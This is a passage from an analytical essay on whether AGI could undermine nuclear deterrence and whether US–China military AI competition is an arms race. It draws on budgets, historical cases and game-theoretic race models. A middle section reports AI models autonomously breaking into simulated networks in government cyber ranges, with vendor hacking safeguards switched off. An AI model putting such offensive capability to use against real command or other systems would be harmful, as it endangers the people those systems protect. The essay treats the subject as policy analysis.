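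Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and a state facing conquest cares a great deal.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that the effect of AGI on deterrence matters more than who develops AGI first. If deterrence survives, the leader could win proxy wars around the world, because no rival would credibly threaten nuclear war over them. Losing the race might leave the United States unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but the country could still protect its own territory. This would be a huge shift in power but not a decisive advantage.

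### Finding every submarine and launcher

A state planning a disarming strike must be able to find its rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate even the quietest of today's submarines, along with mobile missile launchers. He also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones infiltrating and sabotaging nuclear forces. The drones are speculative. People are already working on the sensors, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough so far. Pruet and colleagues describe efforts to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic trace of a submarine's hull from background noise, and to combine different kinds of signal. AI may also help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical at sea.

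The attacker would need to find and destroy nearly everything. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and each attack on one of them succeeds or fails independently:

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even in the bottom row, the attacker runs a one-in-ten risk of retaliation, and a single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Real attacks would not be independent. If they all relied on one new sensor, they would tend to succeed or fail together. That makes destroying every submarine more likely, but the whole attack would depend on a sensor that the attacker has never tried against this enemy in wartime.

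Fearon's main objection is that nobody could know which row applies. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could not rehearse it. An AGI might produce an estimate, but its owner would have no good way to check it.

The Gulf War suggests that mobile missile launchers are hard to find even for a much stronger military. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, and coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties to hunt them. The official American survey of the air war found no indisputable proof that these aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors are far better now, but Iraq managed to hide its launchers from a coalition that had total control of the air and much newer technology.

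Defenders also have many ways to make the search harder. The Modern War Institute article suggests underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine. Fearon adds hidden stores of weapons and decoys, possibly run by AI, and passes on a colleague's suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine-hunters could not follow. Physics limits the search too, and Goldstein and Salib note that greater intelligence cannot change how engine noise fades in churning seawater.

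Some of these countermeasures are much slower than others. No missile submarine can sail to Lake Baikal, so Russia would have to build or assemble one there, which would take years. A state can put bombers in the air or send launchers out of their garages within hours or days. Fearon's reply is therefore strongest if defenders get some warning or the attacker's weapons are slow to arrive, and weakest if a new way to find submarines appears suddenly and in secret.

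His reply also applies only to states with what he calls well-postured forces, meaning forces that are hard to destroy in a first strike. A country with a few launchers and no quiet submarines is easier to disarm than Russia. The state leading in AI might neutralize some rivals' deterrents and still be deterred by others.

### Stopping the missiles in flight

The attacker could instead try to shoot down whatever the rival launched. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. That was a great success against conventional warheads, but if the warheads had been nuclear, the 1% that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

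He expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This would make up for random failures. If each interceptor independently had a 50% chance of hitting, ten would stop a missile 99.9% of the time. But extra interceptors don't help much with failures they all share, such as being unable to tell warheads from decoys. Fearon adds that hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. If an onboard computer chose the turns at random, even a superintelligence could not predict them.

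A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and Fearon asks why a desperate state could not move small nuclear devices the same way. Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in 2025. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel under any missile defence, apparently partly because it was worried about American missile defences.

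Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme option. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a large nuclear stockpile on its own territory. The smoke might cause a *nuclear winter*, a collapse of the climate that would ruin the attacker too. Missile defence could not stop this because there would be no missiles to intercept. The threat is suicidal, so an attacker might not believe it.

Many of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Smuggled warheads can get lost or fall into the wrong hands. Goldstein and Salib think a frightened government might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that retaliates automatically. They think either step would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without giving any state a decisive advantage.

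### Disabling the order to launch

Cyberattack needs less hardware than the other routes. According to Goldstein and Salib, attackers can't hack the weapons directly because no network connects them, but they might hack the systems that carry launch orders. Fearon proposes *air-gapping* these systems, or keeping them physically separate from outside networks, and using strong encryption with printed tables of random codes where radio is unavoidable. American nuclear command and communications include more than 250 separate systems, according to the Modern War Institute article, so an attacker has many places to start but must also defeat many backups.

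Cutting a rival's communications with its weapons would probably work only temporarily, as Fearon says, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the rival restored contact. It could also set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic system designed to pass launch authority down if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

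Researchers can measure how well AI breaks into computer networks, though not the power to disarm a state. AISI does this with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

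In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system.

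AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had done so.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
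| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The count of 12 comes from Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

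With only ten attempts, a score of 3 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The difference on Zero Energy is too large to be luck. AISI says the new models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The tests were also easier than a real attack. On the first two ranges, the models started with access to an undefended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy's network had automated protection but no human defenders, that one important Windows security feature was off, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off. The models only had to obtain the scrambled form of one administrator's password.

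Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. The same article mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry.

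Disarming a nuclear state is much harder than any of these. The attacker would have to get into systems with no outside connection, disable many of them at once, and keep them disabled while trained people tried to repair them. The attack would also have to be extremely reliable. After twelve successes in twelve attempts, an attacker could be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above about 78%. To be equally confident of a rate above 99.9%, the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and no one can practise that many times on a rival's real command system.

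The cyber results are better evidence for the speed premise. AI models went from failing a test to passing it every time within one generation, although the test's creators had expected it to last much longer. This improvement did not depend on manufacturing. A government that relied on the same kind of forecast for its own networks would have had very little time to respond.

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before an enemy finds them. Fearon suggests that if both sides can penetrate each other's military networks, both will trust their own systems less and may be more reluctant to start a war. He takes more seriously the possibility that only one state could clean its own networks and disable its enemy's. That state would have a great advantage in conventional operations, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

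### Where the disagreement lies

Most of the disagreement is about second-strike forces. Someone could accept Aschenbrenner's claims that one state could have a long lead, rapid development and an unbeatable army, and still agree with Fearon that invading a nuclear power would be too dangerous.

Fearon complains that arguments about superintelligence can turn into Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. Each time he proposes a countermeasure, someone can imagine an AI clever enough to defeat it. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to anyone who keeps imagining new countermeasures. Fearon's argument is stronger for now because many of his countermeasures already exist, while a sensor that reveals every submarine does not. The attacker also has to defeat every countermeasure, because the defender needs only one to work.

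A realistic naval exercise could provide strong evidence for either side. It would support Aschenbrenner's view if a navy tracked all of its own missile submarines for months, even though their crews knew how the search worked and did everything they could to escape it. It would support Fearon's if the crews kept escaping with cheap decoys as the sensors improved. A similar test for command systems would be whether an AI could repeatedly take over a copy of an air-gapped network while skilled defenders used an equally good AI to try to stop it. Success against defenders without AI would be much weaker evidence.

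Governments would keep most such results secret. Outsiders are more likely to see nuclear states react, for instance by keeping submarines in guarded waters, building many more mobile launchers or authorizing more officers to launch. These changes would show that governments had begun to doubt their second-strike forces, but not whether the doubts were justified.

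## Whether the competition in military AI is an arms race

If China built more mobile missile launchers because it feared American AI, and the United States then bought more sensors to find them, almost anyone would call that an arms race. But people also use the phrase "AI arms race" for everything from drone factories to competition between chatbot companies, and some of these rivalries have little to do with arms.

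A competition is an arms race if it passes three tests:

1. **Rivals.** Each state is arming against a particular opponent.
2. **Response.** Each builds up because of what the other has or may soon have.
3. **Pace.** Each builds faster than it would have chosen to without the other.

Ordinary modernisation fails the pace test, since an army that replaces worn-out radios with better ones would have done so anyway. In commercial competition, companies compete for customers. In a race to adopt, states compete to make good use of a technology that they can all obtain. A state can spend as much as its rival and still lose that race because it lacks training or officers willing to use the technology.

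Researchers look for unusually fast growth in military spending because nobody can observe what a state would have spent without its rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) relies on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Wallace treated spending growth of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as normal. In arms races he expected more than 10%, and sometimes 20 to 25%. The growth also had to come from the rivalry and not from domestic causes.

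### Britain, Germany and the dreadnoughts

The naval race before the First World War is a clear case of an arms race. The German naval law of 1900 called for a fleet so strong that even the greatest sea power, which could only mean Britain, would risk its position by fighting it. Britain brought more of its fleet home. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship second-rate, and Germany then began building dreadnoughts too.

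In 1909 British ministers argued over whether to order four dreadnoughts or six, then ordered eight because they feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. Three years later Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, stated Britain's response to its rival more exactly than governments usually do. He announced that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme.

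Even here the forecasts were poor. In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany would have at least 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but Germany had nine.

Spending also grew less dramatically than the word "race" suggests. British naval spending rose by about half in the five years before the war, or 8 to 9% a year, and the navy took only a little over half of the military budget. Wallace's 10% threshold, applied strictly, would exclude the British side of a race that Scharre himself calls a classic example, so growth below 10% is weak evidence that no race is happening.

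### Scharre's objection and the new American budgets

Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. In October 2025, Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1% and that the United States and China were in an "adoption competition".

His figure is good evidence that AI has not taken over defence budgets, but states could be in an arms race even if AI is a small share of their spending. If two states each spent 1% of their military budgets on AI and doubled that amount every year in response to each other, the increases would add about 1% to total spending in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third. Dreadnoughts were expensive enough that a race to build them showed up in total military spending, but a race in software and cheap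 drones could go on for years before it did.

The share may also be out of date. In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress its 2027 budget request. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, includes $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

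Most of the new money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which absorbed the Replicator programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The group had $225.9 million in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much. But a Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the request brings all the department's work on uncrewed systems under coordinated oversight for the first time, so some of the increase probably reflects a change in how existing work is counted.

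The administration also wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon plans to build secure data centres at several sites and fill them with AI supercomputers.

| What is counted | Amount | Share of that budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
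| Drones, counter-drone and other autonomous systems, 2027 request | $74.2 billion | 5.1% |
| The same plus AI infrastructure, 2027 request | $120.2 billion | 8.3% |
| Drone and counter-drone funding in the Senate's 2027 bill | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

The rows measure different things. Many drones use little AI, and the request includes a drone that refuels other aircraft. The drone money is also meant to last several years. If the Pentagon spread the $53.6 billion and the $46 billion over five years, the 8.3% would fall to about 3%.

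Congress may not provide most of it. Both sums are part of a separate $350 billion package, which the administration hoped to pass through a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. As the 11 December funding deadline approached, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the package appeared to have reached a dead end. The last row of the table comes from *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own bill. The bill includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG, a large increase on $225.9 million but less than a tenth of the request.

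Whether total American spending passes Wallace's threshold also depends on the package. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an increase of $445 billion, or 42%. Without the package's $350 billion, the increase would be about 9%, before adjusting for inflation. Scharre's 1% may still be roughly right if Congress rejects the package, but he will need a different argument for his conclusion if something like it passes.

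Fast growth alone doesn't show that the United States is responding to China. Some of the evidence suggests that it is. Replicator was aimed particularly at the Pacific, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the adversaries that prompted its recommendations. But it also lists Russia, Iran and North Korea, and criticizes the American military for being slow to learn from recent wars. The Department of War promotes the budget partly as a way to create hundreds of thousands of jobs, which is the kind of domestic cause that Wallace excluded.

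### What the Chinese armed forces want from AI

China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is fast but below Wallace's threshold. The budget doesn't show how much goes to AI, and many outsiders think China's total defence spending is higher than announced.

The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at what Chinese officers and military researchers write. It analysed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), along with officers' public statements. It describes a three-step plan. Mechanisation gives the PLA enough modern weapons, and "informatization" connects those weapons and collects their data. "Intelligentization" then uses AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and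 automate some of the weapons.

Much of the writing is about kill chains. Two authors from an air defence brigade imagine software that lists targets and assigns each to the weapon best placed to hit it, much as a taxi app assigns drivers. Other researchers work on drone swarms. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one operator could control more than 200 drones. The PLA is also using AI in its warehouses, and its researchers want to use it to predict when equipment will break.

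China clearly passes the rivals test. The PLA wants to match or surpass the American military by mid-century, and a professor at one of its universities wrote of opening a "new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. The evidence on response and pace is much weaker. Xi Jinping set out the three steps in 2020, well before the recent American drone budgets, and a staged plan with a deadline decades away looks a lot like modernisation. Journal articles can't settle this because, as Wang and colleagues warn, they may not reflect what PLA units do.

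PLA writers complain about too little data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI, which fits Scharre's idea of an adoption competition. More money would help with some of these problems, but it would not quickly produce commanders who know when to distrust a computer.

The United States and China are rivals in military AI, but there is little public evidence that either is adjusting the pace of its work in response to the other's programmes. The case for calling this an arms race would be much stronger if the PLA sped up its drone programmes in response to the American request, and American officials then used that to justify their next request.

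### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine obviously pass the rivals and response tests, since each keeps changing its drones and defences to counter the other's.

The term "arms race" may not apply during a war. The political scientist Samuel Huntington limited it to peacetime in his 1958 definition. Ukraine would be buying weapons as fast as it could even if Russian drones had stopped improving in 2023, so it is hard to say that the drone contest made it arm faster overall. The contest did change what Ukraine bought, such as drones controlled through kilometres of cable because radio control was unreliable. Scharre points out that biologists also use "arms race" for predators and prey that keep adapting to each other, and this meaning fits the front line well.

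The war may also be speeding up military AI elsewhere. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that wars other than those between great powers are likely to accelerate competition in military AI because they test new weapons and spread them. "Likely" means roughly 55 to 75% on the British intelligence scale, and it applies only to the direction of the effect, not its size.

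American planners seem to be learning from other countries' wars. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* justifies new industrial spending partly by the gap in recent conflicts between what cheap drones cost and what it costs to stop them. If China and the United States both buy drones because of what they saw in Ukraine, they are responding to the same war rather than to each other, and their budgets could rise together for years without an arms race.

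### Chips, data centres and the race to AGI

The two governments respond to each other more visibly over chips and raw materials. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China has restricted exports of minerals used in American weapons. The Department of War says the Chinese restrictions exposed its dependence on a single adversary, and it wants $48.8 billion to secure supplies of critical minerals.

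This contest passes the rivals and response tests, and probably the pace test, because both governments are paying for mines and factories that companies would not have built on their own. But much of it consists of holding the other side back, whereas Britain had few ways to hold back German shipyards before 1914. Most AI chips also go to civilian users. "Industrial rivalry" is therefore a better name, at least until armed forces buy a large share of the chips. The Pentagon's planned data centres would be a step in that direction.

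The companies' race towards AGI is further from an arms race. The companies do respond to each other. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. But *AI and Arms Races*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that these companies want revenue and market share, and that the leading ones are not building weapons. The AI Futures Project also estimates that the top American companies are zero to two months apart, so an American company's closest rival is usually another American company, and they would still compete with each other if China stopped building AI.

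One objection is that commercial spending on AI should count as military spending, since American forces used a commercial language model to help choose targets in Iran. Scharre replies that including private money would raise the totals but make the word "arms" less accurate, because most of that money has nothing to do with weapons. Similarly, nobody counted Britain's ocean liners as warships, although its merchant shipyards contributed to its naval strength.

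The comparison with liners is flawed because a data centre can switch to military work much faster than a liner could be turned into a battleship. A data centre that serves banks on Monday could be analysing satellite images for an army on Tuesday. Counting all commercial AI as arms would exaggerate the build-up, but leaving it all out would omit forces that a state could call on very quickly. The degree of government control over the companies matters most. If a government orders them to hurry because it fears a rival's AGI, commercial competition becomes much closer to an arms race.

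### What to count when ships matter less

An arms race is easier to recognise when the weapons are easy to count, as tanks and warships are. If cheap autonomous weapons make those less useful, a state's military strength will depend more on its chips, AI models, trained staff and factories, which are harder to count.

American budgets don't yet show drones replacing crewed ships and aircraft. The administration requested more for drones and other autonomous systems ($74.2 billion) than for new ships ($65.8 billion), but it also asked to raise purchases of the crewed F-35 fighter from 47 to 85. The Senate's bill includes $42 billion for shipbuilding, nearly seven times as much as for drones and counter-drone systems.

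Scharre told Rodriguez that a state can see that its rival has three times as many aircraft, but has no good way of knowing, without fighting, whose swarming algorithm is better. Even the number of chips can mislead. Suppose one state has five million AI processors, and another has one million but needs only a third as much computing for the same work. The first state's real advantage is five to three, although a count of processors would show five to one. If the first state then copies its rival's software, its advantage becomes five to one, but an observer who watched only the data centres would see no change.

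Such copying is common. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) think o1 helped DeepSeek just by proving that the approach worked, even though OpenAI revealed little about its methods. They accept that leads in advanced chipmaking have lasted for decades, because they depend on huge investments and on skills that are hard to write down. This suggests that chip factories deserve closer attention than AI models' test scores.

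A government can count a rival's drone factories more easily than it can assess the rival's AI, but the rival's drone output also depends on how many civilian factories could switch to making weapons. RAND suggests that China may have an advantage in making that switch because it leads the world in producing cheap drones. In 1909 the British Admiralty could count slipways and gun turrets and still expected nearly twice as many German ships as there turned out to be. A government trying to assess a rival's AI has much less information than the Admiralty had.

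### Whether calling it a race helps to create one

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can cause one. An official who believes in the race spends more and drops safeguards. The rival sees this as a threat and does the same. The official then has evidence that the race was real.

American officials talk about AI as a race. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War, said that in military AI "speed wins", and that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of AI that doesn't quite do what people want.

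But for years, talk of an AI arms race had little effect on budgets. Officials were discussing the possibility by 2018. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt warned about China and called for a five-fold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Yet on the figures Scharre uses, AI's share of the defence budget rose only from about 0.7% to about 1% between 2020 and 2025. The very large requests came in 2026, after four years of drone warfare in Ukraine. They look more like a response to that war than to talk of an arms race, although such talk may have made them easier to justify.

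The British scare of 1909 is better evidence for Arbel and Tokson. Crowds and newspapers demanded eight dreadnoughts with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and this pressure helped push the government to order them. Germany really was building a fleet, so the slogan sped up an existing race rather than starting one, but it did so when Britain had badly overestimated German progress. AI is even harder to measure than a fleet, which makes this kind of mistake easier to make.

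Arbel and Tokson also object that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. The dreadnought race had none either, so their objection doesn't show that there is no arms race, though it is a good reason not to promise voters that the country will "win".

Scharre had already warned in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the idea of an AI arms race brings risks of its own. He worried mainly that armed forces would cut corners on testing. One of his examples is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet a schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, and the problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Armed forces can cut corners without an arms race, so dropping the term "arms race" would remove only some of the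 pressure to do so.

Talk of an arms race is also useful in domestic politics. Arbel and Tokson quote technology lobbyists who used competition with China to argue against state regulation of AI. If a government builds up its military mainly because of lobbying or the promise of jobs, Wallace would not call the result an arms race. But a planner in Beijing has no reliable way to tell why the Pentagon asked for 240 times as much money for its drone group, and may decide it is safest to assume the money is aimed at China. If the PLA therefore builds more drones and the United States responds, a build-up that began for domestic reasons will have become an arms race.

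## How uncertainty about AI's effects drives or restrains an arms race

The planner in Beijing must also consider that the same drones could defend American bases or attack Chinese ports. This ambiguity feeds what political scientists call the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps takes the idea from Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 about states that can't distinguish defensive measures from offensive ones and so assume the worst. Much military AI is hard to classify as either. For example, software that searches satellite pictures for missile launchers can help a state detect a surprise attack or plan one.

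Two states can end up in an arms race this way even if both would rather avoid it. Suppose each of them values the possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented, and higher is better):

| What the state does | Rival holds back | Rival builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Builds up | 3 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But a state that puts the probability of a rival build-up at *p* has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* from building up. Building up is better when *p* is above one third, so a state may arm even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each state another reason to suspect the other.

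Forecasts of what AI will do affect the 0, the value of holding back while the rival builds up. A government that thinks the rival's lead could become a decisive advantage might put −10 there, and then a suspicion of about 8% is enough to make it arm. The forecast doesn't have to be true to have this effect. (If the government also expects to gain a great deal from leading, the 3 may rise above 4, and it will race even when it is certain that the rival won't.)

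### When both sides expect to win

Arms races don't have to end in war. In 1995 James Fearon asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. They could avoid that destruction by agreeing in advance on a division of what they are fighting over that reflects who would probably win.

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.10. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, so it expects 0.55 from fighting and will demand at least that. B puts A's chance at only 0.40, so it expects 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 from fighting and will concede at most 0.50. No division gives A 0.55 and leaves B with 0.50, so at least one of them will prefer war to any division.

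If both had put A's chance of winning at 0.50, A would have accepted a share of 0.40 and B would have conceded up to 0.60. Both would have preferred any division between those figures to fighting, even though they thought either side was equally likely to win. Uncertainty that two states share is therefore fairly harmless in this account. The risk of war arises when their estimates differ by more than the combined costs of fighting, as they do here, where the gap is 0.25 and the combined costs are 0.20.

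A could try to show B why it is so confident, but Fearon pointed out that states have good reasons to bluff, so B may not believe A. Showing the evidence can also destroy A's advantage. If A is counting on a flaw in B's air defence software, telling B about the flaw lets B fix it.

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes such disagreements more likely because people can't count it as they count planes or missiles, and because tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. For example, B's generals might have reached their estimate of 0.40 honestly, without knowing that A was already inside their network.

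The same arithmetic is somewhat reassuring about nuclear powers. If the damage from war were 0.13 for each side instead of 0.10, A would accept as little as 0.52 and B would concede up to 0.53, so they could settle despite disagreeing just as much. The damage to each side from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost anything they might fight over. Disagreement about AI therefore seems more likely to cause arms races and crises between the United States and China than a deliberate all-out war. It could still cause a limited war that each side expected to stop before it escalated.

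An expected shift in power can also cause war, even when both sides agree on the odds of winning and the losses from fighting. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.50 today and will be 0.80 next year, when its new AI is ready, and that war would lose each side 0.10 of the value at stake. B can get 0.40 by fighting now. Next year A could get 0.70 by fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves B at most 0.30. A can promise to leave B with 0.40, but nothing will hold A to that promise once it is stronger.

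Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that governments would start a *preventive war*, a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. But they think a state might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence may therefore be helping to prevent such a war now. A convincing forecast of superintelligence would help governments prepare, but it would also give the weaker side a reason to act early.

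### A race in which safety costs speed

A race can also end in disaster without a war, if developers neglect safety in order to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with a handful of assumptions:

- Each team has a capability between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
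- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two such enemies know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.3, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3. If it chose complete safety, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7 and have nearly a 70% chance of success instead of certain defeat. Cutting safety to 0.3 removes this temptation because the follower would have to give up safety altogether to catch up. The leader wins the race, but with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have been completely safe.

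In general the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are the dangerous ones. For two teams, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Importance of skill μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
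| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would help it win, so doing so would mostly add danger without changing the result. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams cut corners and strong ones are careful. When they also know their rivals' capabilities, two strong teams may cut corners too if their capabilities are close. Learning about a rival can therefore raise the danger, as in the second and fourth rows. But it lowers the danger in the third row, so even this model doesn't support secrecy as a general rule.

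The column for complete ignorance is also hard to apply, because it assumes that teams don't know how good they are. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth for AI researchers in 2013, but companies can now compare their models on public tests. Comparing the last two columns is more useful, but the result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead.

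Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. They studied two states and allowed for luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability:

*P* = *e*<sup>*mk*₁</sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk*₁</sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*₂</sup>)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10, and almost always when *m* is 100.

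They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. They also found that when capabilities are revealed, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and drop their precautions. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. Openness between rivals is therefore usually safer than the earlier model suggested, except in the highly decisive races that people who expect a decisive advantage have in mind.

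It isn't clear how decisive a race to AGI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology refines an existing one, and only slightly decisive when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If AGI needs only more computing power, the race would be closer to the first case.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, predicts that a state that is behind won't use a dangerous technology before catching up if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or that state isn't very capable. The main worry is therefore a lagging state that is both capable and very hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect in its title, though an idealised experiment is weak evidence about how a government would behave.

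All these models leave out a common mistake, which is to be confident but wrong about a rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that can't see its rival's capability still knows the correct range of possibilities. Governments, however, have sometimes been sure they were behind a rival that was hardly competing.

### Racing against four missiles

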